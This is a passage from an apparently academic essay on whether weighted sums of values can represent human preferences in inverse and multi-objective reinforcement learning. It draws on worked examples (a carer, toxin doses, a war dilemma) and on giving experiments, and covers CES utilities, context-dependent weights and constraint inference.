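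Decision analysts try to check such conditions with the person concerned. For his doctoral research, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk that doctors might not get the blood they asked for against the amount that would expire if she ordered too much. Keeney verified utility independence for shortage and expiry before fitting a formula to her preferences. He also describes a study in which Yntema and Klem had twenty US Air Force pilots judge how safe it was to land with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem used a more general formula than the product, with three curves and eight constants. They compared its predictions with each pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory.

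The studies of weight recovery described earlier adopt the weighted sum without this kind of check. Behaviour alone rarely allows one, because people seldom face the right pairs of gambles. An analyst can also go back to someone whose answers conflict, which an observer who only watches can't do. Keeney and Raiffa, whom Baron quotes, found that people are usually unsure about some of their answers and can revise those without giving up anything they feel strongly about.

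### Adding up over time

The weighted sum also assumes that a trajectory's score on each value is the total of its steps' scores. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car, where many light bumps don't add up to one serious crash. This case is easy to fix, because the value reward can score each impact by the injury it is likely to cause instead of by its force.

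Harm that depends on a running total is more difficult. In their main example, a company has three workers who handle toxic substances and three tasks to assign each day. Skilled workers absorb less of the toxin. Leaving out random variation, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (most skilled) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (least skilled) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

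If the company adds up the doses, it should give task 1 to worker 1, task 2 to worker 2 and task 3 to worker 3 every day, for a total daily dose of 35.5. Worker 1 absorbs 525 over a 30-day month. Mertens and colleagues convert doses into scores that fall from 1 to 0 as harm increases, with the steepest drop at 25 for a day and at 400 for a month. Worker 1 scores 0.98 on a typical day but only 0.08 for the month.

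Swapping tasks with worker 2 on some days would reduce worker 1's monthly total, but on those days worker 2 would absorb 28, which scores only 0.18. The best schedule for limiting daily harm therefore differs from the best one for limiting monthly harm, and a responsible employer has to consider both. Mertens and colleagues report that scoring single days, whole months or long-run averages leads to different policies, and that considering all three together leads to yet another. Under a weighted sum of the doses, rotating tasks is never better than repeating the best single assignment every day, whatever the weights, and it is equally good only when several assignments tie.

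Taking turns has the same structure. Roijers and colleagues give a numerical example that could describe a parent dividing attention between two children. The parent wants the child who gets less attention to have as much as possible, and can now give the children either 4 points each or 0 and 5. If they have already had 3 each, 4 each is best. If they have had 5 and 0, it is better to give 0 and 5, which brings both to 5, because 4 each would leave the second child with only 4.

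A parent may choose differently between the same options depending on what the children have already had. A weighted sum doesn't include this history, so no fixed weights can favour different choices when only the history differs. To an observer who doesn't record the past, the parent seems to make different choices in the same situation. The maximum-entropy model would treat this as inconsistency, even though the parent is following a clear principle. Repaying a favour and making up for neglect also depend on what happened earlier.

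### Risk and Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum ranks policies by their average outcomes, so it ignores risk. Suppose a rescue team can save 5 people for certain, or take a dangerous route that saves 11 people half the time and nobody otherwise (the numbers are from an example by Skalse and Abate). The dangerous route ranks higher because it saves 5.5 people on average. Saving people is the only value here, so changing the weights can't make the safe option rank higher.

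The team could score each outcome by the square root of the number of people saved. The safe route would then score 2.24 and the dangerous one 1.66. This works if the whole rescue is a single step. If the team saves people one at a time, the square root has to be taken of the final total, and Skalse and Abate prove that a reward for individual steps can't reproduce that.

The best-known argument for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved a theorem about groups in 1955. As Skalse and Abate state it, there is a finite set of possible outcomes, and the theorem makes three assumptions:

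- Each member of the group has a utility for each outcome and ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility.
- The group as a whole also has a utility for each outcome and ranks prospects in this way.
- If two prospects have the same average utility for every member, they have the same average utility for the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

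This applies to one person if the person's values take the place of the members. Under the third assumption, the person must then be indifferent between any two policies with the same average on every value. The carer's two coin tosses have the same averages, 0.5 for safety and 0.5 for freedom, but the carer isn't indifferent between them. So someone who doesn't add up their values can reject this assumption.

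The assumption seems more plausible for a group of people. If no member minds which of two prospects the group chooses, nobody seems to have grounds to complain. But safety and freedom are values rather than members of a group, and the man in the carer's charge may well complain about getting only one of them.

Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as a reinforcement learning counterpart of Harsanyi's. It was harder to prove because there can be infinitely many trajectories and because it covers only the prospects that some policy can produce. It also starts from rules that consider only averages. Both theorems show what follows if someone ranks policies by averages and wants a single reward to represent the ranking, so neither is evidence that people's values are linear.

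### A person who always chooses balance

Suppose the carer has three options each day. Locking the door scores 1 on safety and 0 on freedom. Letting the man wander alone scores 0 on safety and 1 on freedom. Going for a short walk with him scores 0.45 on both. The carer's formula gives the walk a utility of 0.351 and each of the other options 0.3, so the carer chooses the walk every day.

Like the driver's third route, the walk isn't the best option for any positive weights. It would have to score at least as well as both alternatives:

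0.45 w1 + 0.45 w2 ≥ w1

0.45 w1 + 0.45 w2 ≥ w2

Adding these gives 0.9 (w1 + w2) ≥ w1 + w2, which is impossible if the weights add up to more than zero.

The maximum-entropy model still returns an answer, which depends on the constraints that the observer puts on the weights:

| Constraint | Best-fitting weights (safety, freedom) | Predicted share of walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both negative, growing without limit | Approaches 100% |
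| No negative weights | 0, 0 | 33% |
| No negative weights, and they add up to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 32% |

If the search starts with both weights at zero, the model predicts each option a third of the time, which gives an average of 0.483 on each value. The carer gets only 0.45 on each, so the gradient is -0.033 for both weights and the search lowers them. The model cannot represent a preference for balance, so the weights become negative, as if the carer wanted less safety and less freedom.

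If the observer rules out negative weights, the search stays at zero, and the carer appears to value nothing. If the weights must also add up to 1, they come out equal. Equal weights predict the carer's actual choice slightly less often than random guessing would, even though they look like a sensible description of someone who values both. Assuming a more consistent carer makes the prediction worse. With both weights at 20, the predicted share of walks is only 6 per cent.

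Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can imitate the carer perfectly. If it starts with the locked door, it next tries letting the man wander, and then finds the walk using weights of about -0.71 on each value. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some reward. An IRL method that wasn't limited to weighted sums of safety and freedom could therefore just reward walks, but that reward wouldn't show how the carer weighs the two values.

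An observer would notice that something was wrong by checking the predictions, but not by reading the weights alone. The simulated answers in Peschl and colleagues' Delivery test also favoured balance, in the form of a target ratio that no weighted sum could produce.

The ban on negative weights is also an assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude people who want to work against a value, so someone can at most ignore it. But a person may think that obedience to authority is bad in itself, or want wrongdoers to suffer. The ban makes the first person appear indifferent to obedience. Lifting it creates a different problem, because a negative weight could then mean either real opposition to a value or, as with the carer, a wish for balance.

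### Alternating between the extremes

The usual reply, which also applied to the driver's third route, is that mixing the extremes does better. Locking the door on half the days and letting the man wander on the others averages 0.5 on both values, which is better than 0.45. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when policies may involve chance and later rewards count for less, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a simple choice in which this fails if policies cannot involve chance.

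Strict alternation works without randomness, but it requires remembering what happened the day before. With discounting, the extreme that comes second counts for slightly less. In the carer's case, alternating beats the walk on both values if the discount factor is above about 0.82.

Whether this satisfies the person depends on what they care about. The carer's formula gives opposite answers depending on whether it applies to the long-run average or to each day:

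| | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility of each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk every day | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| Alternating between the extremes | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.300 |

For the man with dementia, being safe on Monday doesn't make up for wandering into traffic on Tuesday, so alternating would be a terrible idea. But suppose a volunteer can spend each Saturday at a food bank or an animal shelter, or divide the day between them and lose some time travelling. If these options have the same scores as the carer's, alternating is clearly better and harms nobody.

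Scalarised expected returns measure the utility of the average outcome, while expected scalarised returns measure the average utility of the outcomes. The two criteria always agree when utility is linear. Hayes and colleagues recommend the second for medical treatment, because patients care about their own results. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the first with a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average speed and power use.

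Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give an example in which it matters how often an agent alternates between objectives. A delivery company has two large clients and doesn't want to neglect either. If its truck serves one client for a whole run and the other on the next, the deliveries are fair on average, but a client who gets nothing during a run may cancel the contract. Alternating between deliveries within each run gives both clients something every time.

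Recovered weights can't distinguish these attitudes. If the weights must add up to 1, a volunteer who alternates between the food bank and the shelter gets 0.5 and 0.5, and so does one who divides every Saturday between them. These weights don't fully describe even the volunteer who alternates, because they give every mixture of the two extremes the same score. A machine with these weights could send the volunteer to the food bank every Saturday and never to the shelter.

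### The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum is exactly right in some situations. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods that someone can buy and sell on an open market. Only the total value at market prices matters, because the owner can sell a surplus of one good to cover a shortage of another. A charity with a large budget may be in a similar position when it makes small decisions, since savings in one programme can pay for more of another. This justification does not extend to a patient's consent, which has no such market.

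The main practical advantage of a weighted sum is that it lets standard algorithms treat several values as one reward. With other formulas, the scores of the steps may not add up to the score of the whole trajectory. In a simplified version of an example from Roijers and colleagues, the aim is to collect 3 points on each of two values, and the penalty is half the larger shortfall. If one step yields 0 and 3 and the next yields 3 and 0, the total is 3 and 3, so there should be no penalty, but scoring the steps separately gives a penalty of 1.5 for each step. An algorithm can avoid this mistake by including the running totals in the state, but Roijers and colleagues warn that the number of states can then become unmanageable.

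This advantage is shrinking. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies utilities that flatten out as totals grow, which can express fairness or caution about risk. Applying such a curve to a noisy estimate of an average gives a biased result, and earlier methods of the same type needed many more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's method needs samples in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, which is also the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the method finds a good policy for a utility that is already known. Inferring the utility from behaviour is a separate problem, and every extra curve or interaction adds parameters that the data may not determine.

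Weights are also easy to read. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that their weighted sum can't represent more complex preferences, but they expect that replacing it with a neural network would make the model much harder to interpret. That is a good reason to start with a weighted sum, but readable weights are useful only if they describe the person reasonably well, which the carer's weights did not do.

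The strongest general defence of a weighted sum is probably that it can be a good approximation when the options don't differ much. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* discusses using simple formulas as approximations when their conditions don't hold. Keeney also suggests fitting different formulas to separate ranges of the values.

A weighted sum can closely approximate the carer's formula for small changes. When safety and freedom are both at 0.45, a small gain in either raises utility by 0.48 times that gain, so equal weights are right. If both values rise by 0.05, the weighted sum predicts a utility gain of 0.048, and the true gain is 0.049.

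The right weights depend on the starting point. Suppose a carer is weighing a man's safety against his freedom. If the man is already very safe (0.9) and has little freedom (0.1), a small gain in safety is worth 0.34 per point and a small gain in freedom 0.66. An observer watching the carer make small choices in that situation would conclude that freedom matters to the carer almost twice as much as safety. If the man had plenty of freedom and little safety, the weights would be reversed. Each set of weights would predict the carer's small choices well in the situation it was inferred from, but the weights differ because the man's situation differs, while the carer's priorities stay the same.

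## How human choices depart from fixed weights, and models that allow for it

Someone who adds up values with fixed weights will trade one value for another at a fixed rate. If gaining a unit of one value means giving up less of the other than that rate, they take as much of the first as they can, and if it means giving up more, they take none. They have no reason to stop partway unless the amount they must give up equals their rate. Economists and psychologists have run experiments that vary this amount, and most participants did not choose this way.

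### Dividing money at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 economics students a series of problems in which they divided tokens with an anonymous partner. The number of points a token was worth to the student and to the partner varied between problems. When a token was worth 2 points to the student and 1 to the partner, for example, the student gave up 2 points for each point the partner gained. This price of giving ranged from a quarter of a point to 4 points. Each student solved 8 or 11 problems, and the experimenters paid out one of them at 10 cents a point.

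A student who cares equally about both people's points gives away every token when the price is below 1 and keeps every token when it is above 1. Economists call the two people's points perfect substitutes for such a student. A student who wants equality makes the two amounts equal at any price.

In a 2005 working paper, *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits repeated the experiment with 76 Berkeley students. Each student made 50 choices by clicking on a graph, at prices the computer drew at random. The table shows how many students fitted a simple pattern.

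| | Andreoni and Miller (176 students) | Fisman and colleagues (76 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything at every price | 40 | 20 |
| Perfect substitutes | 11 | 2 |
| Equal amounts for both people | 25 | 2 |
| None of these | 100 | 52 |

(The working paper quotes two of the 2002 counts the wrong way round. The table uses the original figures.)

Keeping everything also fits a weighted sum, with little or no weight on the partner. So 51 of the 176 students and 22 of the 76 behaved as if they had fixed weights, which is 29 per cent in both studies. This is a lower limit, because a student who valued the partner's money at half of their own would also have fixed weights but would fall into the last row. The second study probably had few such students. Fisman and colleagues fitted a curve to the choices of each of the 45 students who were neither wholly selfish nor very inconsistent, and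 only two curves were close to a straight line.

Andreoni and Miller also tested whether anyone would pay to make the other person worse off. They gave 34 students fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the partner, and let them choose what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight students chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when the partner had more tokens, giving up some of their own money to reduce the partner's lead. A fixed negative weight on the partner's money could explain a choice of 0 cents, but not the values in between, because with fixed weights the best choice is either 0 or 10 cents, except in a tie. Only one student ever chose 0.

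### Consistent choices without fixed weights

People whose choices don't fit a weighted sum might simply be erratic. Economists check this by looking for contradictions between choices. Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between themselves and a partner. Each token is worth 2 points to the student or 1 to the partner, and the student chooses 20 points for themselves and 50 for the partner. They could have had 50 and 20 with tokens left over. The values are then reversed, and the student chooses 50 for themselves and 20 for the partner, although 20 and 50 would have left tokens over. If the student thinks more points are better for each person, no single ranking of outcomes can explain both choices.

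The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of several choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices like these satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function, which may be curved, explains them. In the two problems above, a student who wants equality takes 40 points for each person both times. These choices are consistent, but a weighted sum could explain them only if it produced a tie at both prices, which would require two different exchange rates.

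Only 18 of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students contradicted themselves, and a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction for 14 of those 18. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated students choosing at random contradicted themselves when given 8 problems, and 95 per cent when given 11.

The 50 problems in the later experiment gave students more chances to contradict themselves, and only eight never did, all of whom kept everything every time. But most contradictions were small. Fisman and colleagues measured how much the students' budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear, and for 54 of the 76 students, less than 10 per cent was enough. The same was true of only 12 of 25,000 simulated random choosers.

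Both experiments set the student's own income against someone else's, so they are better evidence about generosity than about how people weigh two ethical values. The published article, *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007), adds problems with three people to study how someone trades one stranger's money against another's.

### Civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked participants about a trade-off in which they had no personal stake. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can fight with conventional weapons, which kills only soldiers, or bomb civilians, which ends the war sooner and saves soldiers. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if A doesn't bomb, and sacrificing 4 million civilians saves nearly all of those soldiers.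 A can also sacrifice any smaller number of civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

The 1,745 participants, all adults in the United States, said what they felt was morally right in 21 versions of the dilemma. The ratio of soldiers saved to civilians killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Someone who thinks a civilian's life is worth three soldiers' lives should spare every civilian when this ratio is below 3 and none when it is above 3.

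71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once, and these people chose one 58 per cent of the time when it was available. Six of the versions offered only the two extremes, as most studies of moral dilemmas do, so participants could not show a wish to compromise in them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military decisions, also criticises yes/no dilemmas for leaving finer trade-offs unobserved.

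Compromises alone don't refute fixed weights, because under the maximum-entropy model even a person who chooses by a weighted sum will sometimes compromise as a result of noise. The consistency of the answers is better evidence, since noise should produce many contradictions. The table shows the results when neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war. Each person could make at most 152 contradictions.

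| | No contradictions | Seven or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% |
| Simulated consistent people who slip once | 39% | 76% |
| Simulated random answers | about 0% | 1% |

People who compromised contradicted themselves less often than simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an unconscious system that weighs moral values and picks the best available option. They present this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which a gut prohibition on harm competes with deliberate reasoning about consequences. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory has no mechanism for producing consistent compromises.

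The consistency seems weaker evidence for an unconscious system than they suggest, because a simple conscious rule can also produce it. Someone who always spares half of the civilians and saves half of the soldiers never contradicts themselves, because these choices maximize a single utility function, the number of surviving civilians multiplied by the number of surviving soldiers. This rule can't be the whole explanation, since on average participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But whichever explanation is right, most participants' answers don't fit a fixed exchange rate. The dilemma was also hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the outcome.

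### One formula from adding to equality

All three experiments used the same family of curves to describe choices, known as the constant elasticity of substitution. For two values it is

u = (a x^ρ + (1 - a) y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the amounts of the two values, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ is a number no greater than 1. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, u approaches the smaller of x and y, so only the worse-served value counts. As ρ approaches 0, u approaches x^a y^(1 - a), and the person spends a fixed share of the budget on each value.

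To see what ρ measures, suppose that one unit of y costs p units of x. The best choice then satisfies

x/y = (p × a/(1 - a))^σ, where σ = 1/(1 - ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a person swaps one value for the other when the trade-off between them changes. If the amount of x they must give up for each unit of y rises by 1 per cent, the ratio of x to y they choose rises by about σ per cent. The elasticity is infinite for a weighted sum, where the slightest change past the tipping point reverses the whole choice, and zero for someone who insists on keeping x and y equal.

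The next table applies the formula to three students, using the a and ρ that Fisman and colleagues fitted to each student's choices. When giving is cheap, the student can keep up to 50 tokens or give up to 100. When it is expensive, the student can keep up to 100 or give up to 50.

| ρ | Elasticity | Cheap: kept, given | Expensive: kept, given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 118 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |
| -0.01 | 0.99 | 25, 49 | 50, 25 |
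| -5.37 | 0.16 | 33, 33 | 38, 31 |

Of the 45 students with fitted curves, 22 had a ρ between 0.1 and 0.9. They kept a larger share of the budget when giving became more expensive, so they leaned towards a larger total. Another 14 had clearly negative values and leaned towards equality. The rest had values close to 1, close to 0 or extremely negative.

The curves also have some predictive power. Andreoni and Miller used theirs to predict that people would cooperate between 6 and 22 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people cooperated 20 per cent of the time.

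However, the weight a is harder to interpret than a weight in a weighted sum. The student in the last row of the table keeps only 53 per cent at a price of 1, even though an a of 0.66 makes them appear to care roughly twice as much about their own money as about the partner's. The ratio of the weights is 1.92, but an elasticity of 0.16 reduces its effect on the choice to 1.92^0.16, or about 1.1.

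Weights aren't even comparable between studies. Guzmán and colleagues raise the weights in the formula to the power 1/σ, so their weight of 0.61 on civilians' lives would be about 0.56 in the version above, for the same judgements.

The formula also needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every score can change the ranking. Suppose two values have equal weights and ρ is 0.5. An option that scores 1.5 on both values then beats one that scores 4 and 0. If someone adds 4 points to every score, the uneven option wins, by 5.8 to 5.5. The same change would not affect a weighted sum's ranking. Lives and tokens have a natural zero, but a fairness score may not. The driver's negative scores for time and fuel don't fit the formula until somebody chooses a zero for them.

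With more than two values, a single elasticity of substitution applies to every pair. A person who readily trades comfort for speed when the rate of exchange between the two values changes would have to trade consent for speed just as readily.

### Planning with a curved utility

A planner can apply a weighted sum to each step and add up the results, but doing this with a curved formula can go wrong, as the earlier example of a penalty for shortfalls showed. Suppose the utility is √(xy), which is the formula with equal weights and ρ near 0, and each of two steps offers scores (x, y) of (4, 1), (1, 4) or (2.4, 2.4). Taking (4, 1) and then (1, 4) gives totals of (5, 5) and a utility of 5, while taking (2.4, 2.4) twice gives a utility of only 4.8. A planner that applies the formula to each step and adds up the results gives the first plan 2 + 2 = 4 and the second 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so it picks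 the worse plan.

The best second step also depends on the first. After (4, 1), the best choice is (1, 4), but after (2.4, 2.4), it is (2.4, 2.4) again. An agent can therefore plan correctly only if the state includes its running totals.

This can make the problem enormous. The firefighter simulation has 1,200 states and two ethical values. If scores came in tenths and a run lasted 50 steps, each running total could take up to 1,001 different amounts, and the number of states could reach 1.2 billion. Many of these combinations would never occur, and a coarser scale would reduce the number further, but each additional ethical value would multiply the number of states again.

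Recovering the utility from behaviour becomes harder too. With a weighted sum, the observer needs only the demonstrator's average total for each value. But someone who gets totals of 5 and 5 on every trajectory has the same averages as someone who alternates between 10 and 0 on one trajectory and 0 and 10 on the next. Under the square-root formula, the first person has a utility of 5 each time and the second has 0, so the observer needs the totals for each trajectory. The search for the best fit can also get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one, because the proof that rules this out requires the score to be linear in the weights.

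One way to keep that guarantee is to add products of the totals as extra terms, each with its own weight, like the safety-times-freedom term in the carer's utility. But the number of terms grows quickly. Five values have ten pairs, so the observer would have to estimate 15 weights instead of 5.

Estimating even the single extra parameter ρ requires choices at several prices. Suppose someone keeps twice as much as they give at a price of 1. This fits a weight of 2/3 with an elasticity of 1, and also a weight of 0.8 with an elasticity of 0.5. At a price of 4, the first combination predicts that the person keeps 8 times as much as they give, and the second predicts 4 times, so a choice at that price would distinguish them. In everyday life, an observer may wait a long time to see the trade-off between honesty and another value change that much. The carer who chose a walk every day faced the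 same options each time. With equal weights, this choice requires a ρ below about 0.87, but it can't show whether ρ is 0.8 or -10.

### Weights that depend on the situation

A person's exchange rate can also change when the amounts stay the same. Guzmán and colleagues asked every participant about the 21 versions twice. In one round, neither side's people had wanted the war. In the other, either the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered. The numbers of lives were the same in both rounds, but 78 per cent of participants changed at least some of their judgements.

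The researchers fitted the curve to the average answers in each case. The last two columns of this table follow from their fitted parameters.

| | Weight on civilians | Elasticity | Soldiers' lives worth one civilian's, when equal numbers survive | Share of soldiers saved, at 2 per civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 67% |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 1.99 | 1.25 | 56% |
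| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 32% |

Participants protected people less if those people had chosen to take part in the war. The weight changed greatly but the elasticity barely changed, so responsibility for the war seems to have affected how much each group's lives counted but not how flexibly participants traded them off.

These are averages, which can change smoothly even when individual choices don't. A group of people with different fixed exchange rates would also save a gradually larger share of soldiers as the terms improved. That can't be the full explanation, because most people compromised, but their individual answers don't show that a typical person has an elasticity of 2.

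Experiments with money also suggest that context matters. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away 23 per cent on average at a price of 1. In two studies that Andreoni and Miller cite, which used a stricter "double blind" procedure, people gave 9.2 and 15 per cent.

One way to model this is to let the weights depend on the context z:

R(s,a) = w1(z) R1(s,a) + ... + wm(z) Rm(s,a)

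If the context z is part of the state, such as whether a patient's life is in danger, the rewards still add up step by step and ordinary planning works, which is a large advantage over a curved utility. The maximum-entropy model also needs little change. For each context, the observer compares how much of each value the person collected with how much the model predicts, and the search still has no local maxima below the global one. Policy orchestration responds to context more crudely, by switching between whole policies.

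Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume one set of weights per person and describe this assumption as strict. They also discuss Osman and d'Inverno's proposal to arrange values in a "value taxonomy", a hierarchy in which a value's meaning and priority can both depend on context.

Estimating context-dependent weights requires data from every context. If the observer divides the inconsistent driver's year of trips evenly among four contexts, such as workdays, holidays, school runs and emergencies, the error in each efficiency weight roughly doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06. Emergencies account for much less than a quarter of trips, so their weights would be far less certain. The options in each context must also involve different trade-offs, or the weights for that context remain undetermined.

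The observer must also decide which differences count as a change of context. With too few contexts, the model averages over situations that the person treats differently. With too many, it can explain almost anything. For example, if every junction on the road network had its own weights, the model could fit nearly any route but could not predict the choice at a new junction. A short table of weights by context is still easy to read, unlike weights that a neural network computes for every state, and people may recognise themselves in it more easily than in a single list.

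Changing weights can be hard to tell apart from a curved utility, as the carer's small choices showed. In the war dilemma, the weight stays at 0.61, but under the fitted curve a civilian's life is worth 1.25 soldiers' lives when equal numbers survive and about 2.5 when four times as many soldiers as civilians survive. Separating the two explanations requires varying the amounts within one context, then changing the context while keeping the amounts fixed. The war experiment did both, but records of everyday behaviour rarely contain both kinds of variation.

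### Limits that people never cross

Some people refuse to trade away a value beyond a certain point, like the surgeon who gives consent strict priority. A model can represent this by keeping the weighted sum but forbidding some states.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, recover such limits and people's weights together. They assume that everyone respects the same limits but that people belong to groups with different weights. Nobody tells the algorithm who belongs to which group. Within a group, the probability of a trajectory follows the maximum-entropy model, except that any trajectory through a forbidden state has probability zero. The algorithm repeats these steps:

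1. For each trajectory, estimate how likely it is to have come from each group.
2. Update each group's weights with the usual gradient, counting each trajectory in proportion to that likelihood.
3. Among the states that nobody visited, find the one whose prohibition would make the demonstrations most probable. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, forbid that state and look for another.

Forbidding a state that no demonstration visits can never make the demonstrations less probable, so the method needs a threshold. Suppose there is a single group and the model's probability of passing through such a state is q. Forbidding the state rules out the trajectories that pass through it, so each remaining one becomes 1/(1 - q) times as likely, and the average log-probability of the demonstrations rises by -log(1 - q).

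With a threshold of 0.05, one of the settings in the experiments, the algorithm forbids any unvisited state that the model predicted would appear in more than about 5 per cent of trajectories. When there are few demonstrations, a state's absence is weak evidence that it is forbidden. Twenty trajectories would all miss a state at this cutoff by chance 37 per cent of the time. With 200 trajectories the probability is below 0.01 per cent, but the algorithm applies the same threshold in both cases because it uses the average improvement per trajectory.

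Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. One kind of simulated traveller preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. Given ten trajectories from each kind, shuffled together, the algorithm marked the water as forbidden and gave each group a strongly positive weight on its preferred ground. But it also marked as forbidden several harmless squares that no trajectory had visited.

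The recovered weights on water were negative, like the simulated travellers' own weights. But the travellers could not enter the water, so their behaviour gave no evidence of how much they disliked it. Forbidding a state therefore makes some weights impossible to recover. This may not matter for predicting behaviour while the restriction holds, but it does matter for estimating how strongly a person would object to relaxing it.

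On a 5 × 5 grid, the mean squared error in the inferred limits was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that don't learn separate preferences. This suggests that separating the groups helps a great deal, but a further test in the paper points the other way. It ran the new method 50 times with one group and 50 times with two:

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in the limits | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
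| Squares marked forbidden that really were | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Truly forbidden squares found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the one-group version roughly matches the published figure of 0.027. So most of the advantage over the older methods must come from something other than separating the groups. The two-group version did explain the trajectories slightly better, a difference Shah and colleagues report as statistically significant.

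More demonstrations reduced the number of false limits at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When the number of demonstrations stayed at 20, larger grids had slightly more false limits because the travellers covered less of the grid. The method is fast, taking at most about five seconds on a 10 × 10 grid, but the user has to choose the number of groups in advance.

A list of limits is easy to read because a rule such as "never operates without consent" needs no units or exchange rate. But a person may avoid something because it is forbidden, because it is unattractive, or because the occasion never arose. The most useful evidence comes from people with different aims who all avoid a state that would have helped at least one of them. Suppose one traveller likes grass and another likes rocks. If neither ever takes a shortcut that would suit both, a limit is a reasonable explanation.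 If neither visits a far corner that would suit neither of them, the observer learns almost nothing.

The method also can't represent a rule that people break occasionally, such as a speed limit. The penalties that Glazier and colleagues recover are better suited to such rules, though they again allow other objectives to outweigh the rule. The method can't represent limits on running totals either, such as a maximum monthly dose of a toxin, unless the state includes the dose so far. The weights remain fixed within each group, so the method would still treat the compromises in the war dilemma as noise.

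Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as a future application. Patients share clinical limits, such as maximum toxicity, but differ in how much quality of life they would give up to live longer. If no patient in a small sample had received a certain drug combination, the algorithm might infer a false limit and forbid the combination for everyone, including patients for whom it would be the best treatment.
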